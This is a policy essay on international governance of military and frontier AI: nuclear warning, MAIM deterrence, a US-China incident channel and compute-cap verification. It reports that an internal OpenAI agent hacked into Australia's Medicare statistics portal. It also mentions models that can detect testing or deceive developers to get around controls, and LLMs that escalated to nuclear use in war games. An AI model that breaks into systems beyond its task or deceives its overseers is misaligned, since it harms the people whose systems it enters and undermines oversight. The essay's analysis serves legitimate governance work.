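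Compliance is also hard to check. An inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for human approval, and a software update can change whether it does overnight. A state that expects its rival to cheat therefore has a reason to refuse a ban it would accept if it could check compliance.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW without the objectors, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would get clearer rules sooner, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Five European states that border Russia have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear an attack.

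Even a strict protocol would solve only part of the problem in the strait, because a drone boat could start a war by firing on a warship without breaking any humanitarian rule. In 2021 the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on encounters at sea. It would set out how unmanned craft should behave near each other. Such an agreement would probably do more to prevent escalation than a humanitarian protocol, and Washington and Beijing could agree on it without waiting for the other CCW members.

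### REAIM and American policy

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The ICRC welcomed the first summit as a sign of political willingness to act. The summits cover all military uses of AI, including intelligence and logistics. Their documents are not binding, yet fewer states now sign them.

| Summit | States endorsing the document | United States | China |
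|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | about 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | about 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

At A Coruña, in Spain, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" between setting responsible limits and the fear of restricting themselves while adversaries did not. The analogy fits the summit document less well, since a state gives up very little by signing a voluntary text. The refusals therefore suggest that the two largest military powers objected even to the appearance of shared rules.

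The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that the weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review many of them before the department develops and fields them. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

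On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11, replacing a Biden administration memorandum. Tanner and colleagues list its four pillars as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The memorandum gave officials until 3 September to update the directive and ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had broken with Anthropic, which refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

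One can reasonably argue that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how an army fights. But the contract rule removes one of the few outside restraints on that decision while Washington is resisting international ones. Other states cannot rely on the directive instead, because an administration can rewrite it without anyone else's approval.

### AI in nuclear command and warning

No government has announced a plan to let a computer launch nuclear weapons. AI is more likely to be used before the launch decision, to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than any team of analysts. A crisis could begin if such a system wrongly reported a launch. The leader would have only minutes to respond, because a land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and might put forces on alert to protect them. The other side's system could then detect the alert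 and report it as preparation for an attack, and both leaders would begin to fear losing their weapons if they waited.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

A better warning system would raise fewer false alarms, but officers might trust it too much. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in 100,000, and a system detects 99% of attacks but also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a real attack is about 9%. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, that probability rises to about 50%. The improved system would raise a false alarm only once in about 270 years, so officers could serve whole careers without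 seeing one. They would probably trust the next alarm far more than a 50% probability justifies.

In the best-known agreement on the subject, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can verify that the other is complying, but neither has much reason to cheat, since no leader gains by handing that decision to a machine. The statement is weak because it covers only the decision itself, so a president who orders a launch because an AI system wrongly reported an attack would still be complying. Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise in 2022 to keep humans involved in actions critical to informing a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out.

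It is unclear whether Trump and Xi have reaffirmed the Lima statement. In November 2026, Bessent reported an agreement on human involvement in major military operations. That would cover a nuclear launch, but Xinhua did not mention the agreement, and Bessent's remark to reporters is weaker than a joint text. A short written statement that also covered warning systems would settle the matter and require little of either side. Other states have tried to add pressure through the UN General Assembly, which passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command in December 2025, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

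Direct communication addresses a later step, when each side tries to interpret the other's alert. CBS News reported that Trump and Xi agreed at their September 2026 summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, alongside the new channel for AI incidents. The hard part is getting the other side to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though a hotline had linked the two ministries since 2008. A useful agreement would therefore name the officers on duty, require them to take calls during a dispute and include regular test calls.

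### Fear of a rival's decisive advantage

A state may also fear AI that its rival has not built yet. Suppose an American laboratory comes close to building AI that can improve itself without human researchers. Chinese officials might conclude that such AI could soon find their submarines or disable their missiles, forcing China to accept whatever terms the United States set. They would then have a reason to attack while they could still resist. American officials, expecting this, would have a reason to hide the project and speed it up. This is a severe form of the security dilemma, because waiting makes each side less safe.

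In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a way to deter states from seeking sole control of superintelligence. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state makes a bid for sole control, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert interference, then moving to open cyberattacks and, if necessary, bombing data centres. A state that expects this has no reason to make the bid. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that great powers are already roughly in this position because AI projects are easy to damage. It recommends making the steps of escalation clear, building data centres far from cities and giving rivals a clearer view of each other's projects.

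Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to respond to an attack that is easy to detect, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike before any attack, based on a forecast about a rival's research. The state therefore needs to know how far the project has progressed and at what point to strike, and it must be able to stop the project without starting a war.

Visibility is the most doubtful of these. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that a state could miss a breakthrough or see one that had not happened. Satellites can find a large data centre, but not a better training method. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states also have spies and hackers, and that deterrence does not need perfect information. Poor security at AI companies supports their point about spies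 and hackers. But it also means that a rival could steal a model's weights, which would be a better option for it than sabotage.

The line is also unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw it at AI research that runs with no humans involved. Companies automate research one task at a time, so there may be no particular day when a project crosses it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development, argued that states would need to set the line much earlier to leave time to react. An earlier line would be safer, but a government would find it harder to accept because it would forbid more research that companies find profitable.

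Finally, retaliation would have to stay limited. Researchers at RAND questioned in 2025 whether sabotage would work reliably and whether the victim would refrain from retaliating. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. But Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium, and it had no nuclear weapons with which to threaten retaliation.

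A simple calculation shows how much the decision to attack a rival's AI project depends on guesswork. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project and a 20% chance of starting a war, and a government thinks the war would be as bad as letting the rival win. If p is the probability that the project would give the rival a decisive advantage, attacking removes an expected loss of 0.5p and adds one of 0.2, so it makes sense only when p is above 40%. At 40%, the government would be attacking a project that posed no such threat six times out of ten. If backups cut the attack's chance of success to 25%, p would have to exceed 80%, and a threat to attack would hardly be credible. But if the government thought losing the race would be five times as bad as the war, then with the original 50% chance of success it would attack whenever p was above 8%.

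Accidents would add to the confusion. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. A Chinese ministry that found an American AI agent in its own systems would have to decide whether the intrusion was a malfunction or the first stage of sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that rivals have the means and motive for sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine for it. That is probably true, and it is a good reason for governments to discuss which projects would alarm them, but it is much weaker evidence that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. MAIM's proposals for reducing uncertainty, such as inspections and agreed thresholds, are more useful, and states could adopt them without threatening attacks.

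### What simulated crises show

Experiments on AI and escalation have mostly tested how language models act when put in charge of a country. In early 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in simulations where eight fictional nations, all run by the same model, chose among 27 kinds of action over 14 turns. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons.

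Another experiment from that year, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Telling the models that they were simulating pacifists made no significant difference.

Those models are long obsolete, but a newer experiment gave more worrying results. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders of nuclear powers. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns, and in 95% of the games at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. Full strategic attacks were rare. No model gave in, although some reduced the violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply.

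These results do not mean that 95% of real crises would go nuclear. Payne ran only 21 games, gave the models a ladder of escalation, and gave them no population to protect. Companies have also released newer models since. The results matter most for a general who asks a model for advice under time pressure, because such advice would be consistent with the wording of the Lima statement. Armies could test for the problem by running the same simulated crisis with two groups of officers, only one of which has a model's advice, and comparing how far each group escalates. The finding about threats is also weak evidence against MAIM, at least if AI systems advise the governments involved.

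### Why civilian agreements leave out military use

Most institutions that deal with AI avoid the subject of its military use. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's treaty leaves out national defence. The UN General Assembly confined its scientific panel to non-military AI.

Governments have practical reasons for excluding military AI. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU has little authority to regulate their armies. Military systems are secret, which makes common tests and public reports difficult. Above all, the exclusion makes agreements easier to reach, because a state that would never let foreigners examine its weapons may still accept rules for hiring software. If the scientific panel had covered autonomous weapons, the dispute that has held up the CCW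 could have held up the panel too.

Separating civilian and military oversight causes the most problems for general-purpose models, since the same model can summarise a patient's records and suggest targets. A civilian regulator may test the model with its safeguards on, while an army uses a version without them that no outside institute has examined. Evidence about failures is also divided, so if a military model misidentifies a convoy because of a flaw it shares with a hospital's diagnostic model, the hospital may never hear about it. Governments could reduce these problems without revealing details of their weapons by sharing general findings, such as a way to make a model ignore its instructions, and leaving out where they found them.

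On 23 September 2026, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite position. The Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them, so for now it can do little more on AI than hear briefings.

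## Warning other states of serious AI incidents

When a government finds a foreign AI agent in its computers, a quick warning from the agent's home country could help it tell an accident from an attack, but no state has a general duty to send one. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a health statistics portal run by the Australian government, which learned of the break-in only in September.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

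Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an AI agent, which it used internally without the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

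| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
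| About 19 September | The last of several central offices, including the prime minister's, hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese speaks about it publicly | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It waited about four weeks before reporting it because it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account. The company later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It sent its email to an inbox for public tip-offs, although Services Australia has a 24-hour security centre. The agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

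The damage seems to have been small. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reported that neither side had evidence of access to patient records. Albanese also said the agent had written files to a server, which OpenAI's public account did not confirm at the time. OpenAI's email, which journalists later obtained, mentions one small test file.

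OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell Australia. Australian privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold, but OpenAI did not run the portal and the agent apparently reached no personal information. Australia's critical infrastructure law requires the system's operator to report incidents, but the operator did not know about this one. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes a possible power to make other organisations disclose breaches quickly, but only those involving government identifiers such as Medicare numbers. The government plans separate AI safety legislation for 2027.

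### Three older warning systems

States have dealt with similar problems before. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments agreed on a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. The International Health Regulations, which took their present form in 2005, cover notification of disease outbreaks. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

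| | Nuclear accident convention | International Health Regulations | Hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | A release of radioactive material that could affect safety in another state | An event that meets two of four criteria, such as being unexpected or likely to spread abroad | Whatever a leader considers urgent |
| Who tells whom | The state responsible for the facility tells affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency | The state where the event occurs tells the World Health Organization (WHO) | One government tells the other |
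| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 48 hours to assess the event, then 24 hours to report it | None |
| Content | Time, place, likely cause, size of the release, weather, protective measures | Case numbers, laboratory results, source, measures taken | Any written text |
| What the receiver may do | Protect its people, ask for more, and use the information freely unless it is confidential | Restrict travel or trade, but give the WHO its reasons if the effect is significant | No rules |

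The nuclear convention's rule on who must give warning suits AI best, because the developer's country can learn of a runaway agent from the developer, while the country where the agent does the damage may not notice anything. The health regulations have the better threshold for reporting, because officials can answer four questions within two days, before anyone knows how bad an outbreak will be. They also let the WHO follow up reports from other sources, such as the press, and ask the government concerned to reply within 24 hours.

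The American-Soviet hotline had no threshold for reporting incidents when it opened. The two governments did not promise until 1971 to tell each other at once about an unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Their operators sent each other test messages every hour. A warning system can therefore be useful even if its terms are vague at the start, provided that the equipment works and someone answers.

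### The American and Chinese versions of the new channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. Both sides left chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Six days later, the two governments published separate accounts of what their presidents had agreed.

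The White House wrote that the United States and China had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue and would "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The text in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is almost the same, but it has "AI" instead of "SI" and schedules the next exchange "in November 2026" instead of "by November 2026". Both versions describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The channel is separate from the memorandum on crisis communication that the two countries' militaries plan to sign.

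On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. He said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and said Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

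It is doubtful that the November round took place as a separate meeting. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Bessent's account the next day was about human involvement in military decisions. Neither account mentions a round of the dialogue or the incident channel. A caption on *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a commentary that the Chinese magazine Caixin published on 24 November, still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month.

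BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a further agreement in Shenzhen, but neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's remarks mention such guardrails. If the governments counted the presidents' conversation as the November exchange, that exchange produced the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described, and perhaps these guardrails. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could finish the work.

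### What the two governments have left open

Neither government has published a threshold for using the channel or a list of what an alert should contain, which Berkowitz noted when the two governments announced the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added in mid-November that public statements did not name the channel's staff or explain what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear who decides that an incident is serious. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that Beijing insists on reciprocity because it does not want Washington alone to define a serious incident.

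Chinese officials seem to have considered the same gaps. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which draws on a source involved in the Chinese side of the talks, lists what the November round could have settled. The two countries would first classify risks and agree on which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a country fails to report.

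The threshold matters because AI incidents are common. Huxiu cites a British organisation, CLTR, that recorded 306 cases of AI systems getting out of control in July 2026. If every such case went through the channel, the officers on duty would receive about ten alerts a day and might soon stop reading them carefully. A narrower rule could cover an agent that enters computers in the other country without permission, or a model that its developer can no longer shut down. Officials can establish either fact early, without estimating the eventual harm.

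### Rules that make companies report

Nearly all frontier AI developers are private companies, so a government's ability to warn other states of serious incidents depends on domestic rules that require those companies to report them.

The OECD's common terms define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Its 2025 reporting framework has 29 items, seven of them mandatory. Regulators could use it as a standard form, but it sets no deadline and does not require anyone to submit the form.

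The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. The code of practice for these models, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines that start when a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. It allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

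California's SB 53, a law on frontier models in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. California may pass reports to the federal government, but the law does not require anyone to inform a foreign government.

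China's cybersecurity rules give operators as little as one hour to report a serious incident to the authorities. Like the Australian rules, they mainly apply to the operator of the damaged network, so a Chinese developer whose AI agent broke into a foreign ministry's network might have nothing to report about its own network.

### When Australia would have heard

The table applies these designs to the Medicare breach, assuming that OpenAI learned of it on 12 August. For designs in which a government sends the warning, the table also assumes that OpenAI told the US government the same day.

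| Design | Does the breach count? | Who receives the report | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | No clear duty | Services Australia's public inbox | 10 September |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, since nobody died or was injured | California's emergency office | 27 August |
| EU code of practice | Perhaps, as a serious cybersecurity breach | European Commission | 17 August |
| Rule like the nuclear convention | Only if Washington thought it significant for Australia | Australia and a central agency | Within a day or so of 12 August |
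| Rule like the health regulations | Yes, as it was unexpected and crossed a border | A central agency, which could tell Australia | 15 August |
| Hotline or US-China channel | Undefined | The other government only | Never, for Australia |

The Californian and European deadlines would not have helped Australia by themselves, because neither set of rules gives it a right to the report. A rule like the health regulations would have brought the warning forward by nearly four weeks. A named contact always on duty could have saved most of the nine days that the news took to spread within the Australian government.

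None of the designs would have produced a warning in the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery favours companies that do not look for breaches, so reporting rules need to come with monitoring rules, such as a duty to search an agent's logs for unauthorised access within a few days of each run.

### Silence, false alarms and warnings that look like threats

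The most likely failure is that nobody reports the incident, because the country that reports first often suffers for it. In November 2021 South Africa told the WHO about a new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. An American laboratory might lose foreign customers by admitting that its agent had broken into a hospital, and the report could also reveal what an unreleased model can do. Victims can have reasons to stay silent too. The Australian documents show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

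Governments could encourage honest reporting by keeping first reports confidential and reducing penalties for companies that report on time. They can also adopt a power like the WHO's to ask a country about an incident it has not reported. If officials keep learning of serious incidents from newspapers while the channel carries only test messages, one side is withholding reports.

AI can also produce the false alarm itself. Huxiu, citing CNN, reports that in spring 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report wrongly said the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN relied on four sources, the Pentagon would not comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the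 matter. Huxiu notes that the New York talks began two days after CNN's story appeared, but neither government has linked the two.

An incident channel might not have caught the chatbot's mistake. American officers who believed the report would have hesitated to ask Beijing about the cargo, because the question could have warned the crew. If the boarding had gone ahead, the channel would have been more useful afterwards, to explain that the operation was based on a false report. Checking the chatbot's sources before anyone gave orders would have been better than relying on the channel.

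A warning can look like a threat. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an American agent has entered the control system of a Chinese power grid. Chinese officials may take the message as a demonstration of what American AI can do, or as a cover story for an attack. The sender can make its claim of an accident more believable by handing over what an attacker would withhold, such as the agent's network addresses, its logs and a way to shut it down. But the first message should leave out details of flaws that other systems share, since the receiver could exploit them elsewhere.

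### Two countries or many

A bilateral channel suits the United States and China because they are currently home to nearly all frontier AI developers and are the two states most likely to mistake each other's accidents for attacks. Two governments can also agree faster than 100, and they may share more when fewer people see the message. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes the two presidents' different approaches in Shenzhen. The channel is still compatible with American policy, because Trump's objection to global rules does not rule out a private line to Beijing. Leaving out chip controls also helped, since neither side had to settle that dispute first.

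The Medicare breach is the best argument for a wider system. Australia builds no frontier models, but an American AI agent still got into its computers, and a line between Washington and Beijing would have left it uninformed. Most countries are in the same position. A wider system could also collect cases from everywhere and show patterns that two governments would miss, such as the same agent failing in the same way in several countries. But sensitive reports would be more likely to leak, and companies and governments would probably put less in them.

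States can use a central agency and also make their own, faster arrangements, as neighbours may under the nuclear convention. Washington and Beijing could start by promising that whenever either learns that one of its developers' AI agents has broken into a third country's systems, it will tell that country's government within a day. They could do this without a new organisation or a shared definition of every serious incident, as long as each country published a contact who was always on duty.

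## Setting limits on AI development and checking compliance

A warning system is useful only once an AI system has done something wrong. Governments could also agree in advance on what developers may not build or do. Few would accept such limits without verification, which means using methods a party cannot easily falsify to check whether it is keeping an agreement. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes would not require the two countries to trust each other. If so, the pact would depend on the quality of the checks, which varies greatly from one limit to another.

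### What an inspector would have to see

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, signed a Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable bans with strong enforcement. By early December 2026 governments had not done so.

A red line can forbid a use of AI, such as mass surveillance, or an ability, such as copying itself to other computers without permission. Inspectors checking a ban on a use would have to monitor more than a billion AI users. If the ban were on an ability, they would have to test models, including unreleased ones, and allow for the possibility that a model can detect that it is being tested. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, would require developers to show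 that their models will not cross the lines, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Developers of today's frontier models would mostly have to rely on experiments, so inspectors would still have to judge whether they had tried hard enough to find the forbidden ability.

A compute cap limits the number of operations a developer may use to train a model. Inspectors would need to know how many chips the developer has and how it used them, but they would not have to judge the model itself.

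Others want to limit the speed of development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranked possible agreements between rival governments by how hard they would be to reach (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing before release would be harder, followed by a speed limit on AI that builds improved versions of itself, and finally a pause. The agreements that are easier to reach are generally harder to check. A government can easily sign a ban on AI-designed pathogens, but inspectors could hardly detect a violation, whereas they could see whether big data centres had shut down for a complete pause.

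To check compliance with a limit on the pace of AI development, inspectors would have to measure that pace, and companies have not agreed on how. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, mention as possible measures the models' capabilities, the allocation of computing power, and the division of resources between running current models and developing new ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when AI above a given capability level appears. Capability is the measure most closely related to the danger, but inspectors can measure it only after the model exists. The allocation of computing power is easier to observe in advance, though a laboratory could report computing power used for research as being used to serve customers.

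The most demanding proposal, from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a halt led by a coalition headed by the United States and China. The coalition would restrict both large training runs and dangerous research while preserving access to current AI applications. Inspectors would have to monitor researchers as well as chips, because a better training method may exist only as an idea in someone's notes.

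In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. China's foreign ministry dismissed his September call for slower development as "fearmongering". Singer expects that China's position may change if Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

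### Why a fixed compute cap wears out

Suppose states forbid training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, roughly 40% of its rated speed. In 100 days, it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹. A developer would need about 29,000 of these chips to reach the limit in that time.

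As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations each year to produce the same ability. The table assumes that methods become three times as efficient every year and that each chip draws about one kilowatt, including its share of the power used by surrounding equipment.

| Years after signing | Operations for the same ability | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW |
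| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 10 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 0.4 MW |

After two years, a developer who obeyed the cap could build a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ operations when the states signed. To keep the original ability out of reach, the states would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which would forbid training runs that had been legal two years before and require inspecting many more organisations. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency is an assumption, but a slower rate only postpones the problem. If efficiency doubles each year, the developer needs fewer than 10,000 chips after about a year and a half instead of one year. Faster chips would reduce the number further, and doubling the length of the run to 200 days would halve it.

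Proposals differ widely on where to set the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four with strict limits, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Reaching those limits in 100 days would take between 290 and 290,000 of the chips in the example. The lowest cap comes from Scher and colleagues, whose proposal would also monitor clusters equivalent to about 16 H100s or larger. A low cap stays effective for longer, but enforcing it requires finding very small clusters from the first day.

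A training cap also misses abilities that a developer gets by letting a finished model work longer on each problem. States could lower the cap on a schedule and test finished models, but they would then need inspectors who can check both chips and models.

### Eight sources of evidence

Most proposals for checking compliance with an agreement combine several methods. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) covers inspectors and cameras in data centres, visits to chip factories, satellite surveillance, power monitoring and protection for whistleblowers.

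Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is, and that nobody is doing large-scale computing without declaring it. They describe six layers of verification, three technical and three based on people, and argue that each could provide meaningful evidence by itself if fully developed. The table adds factory records, outside observation and inspections, and groups some of the paper's layers together.

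| Source of evidence | What inspectors learn | Secrets at risk | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Customers, prices, factory output | Companies keep records; an international register is only proposed |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are | Location and size | In use |
| Declared data centres, with location checks | Which chips an owner admits to having, and roughly where they are | The size of each cluster | Treaty declarations are proposed; companies are starting to use location checks |
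| On-site inspections | Whether the declared chips are there | Layout, equipment, security weaknesses | Exist for export controls; proposed for treaties |
| Records of what chips computed | Whether a training run went as declared | Data, code and the model itself | Research prototypes |
| Security features on chips | Which software ran on them | Potentially everything the chip does | Exist for cybersecurity; not ready for use between rivals |
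| Devices beside chips | Whether traffic or power use fits the declared work | Clues to the model's design | Laboratory prototypes |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Hidden sites, false declarations, intentions | Whatever the person or spy knows | Exist, but not for an AI treaty |

Production records are promising because few companies are involved. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, so inspectors at a handful of factories could count nearly every new chip. They would also need access to China's factories. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Probably nobody has put all of those in one place, but a million chips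 like those in the example could complete a 10²⁶ run in three days.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s may cover only 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which are rare on buildings of that size. A building with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of chillers as a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. In one analysis, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

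Location checks can use the speed of light to show that a chip is within a certain distance of a server. The server, whose location is known, sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with its own secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives one millisecond after the message was sent, the chip must be within 100 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspections as established but invasive.

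Nvidia is requiring AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reported that the company had given no start date, and that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen but not always from the Malaysian data centres across the strait. Nvidia also plans to send inspectors, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods* argues that methods developed for export controls could later serve international agreements. The technology might be suitable, but China would still suspect any device that reports a chip's location.

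### Checking what the chips did

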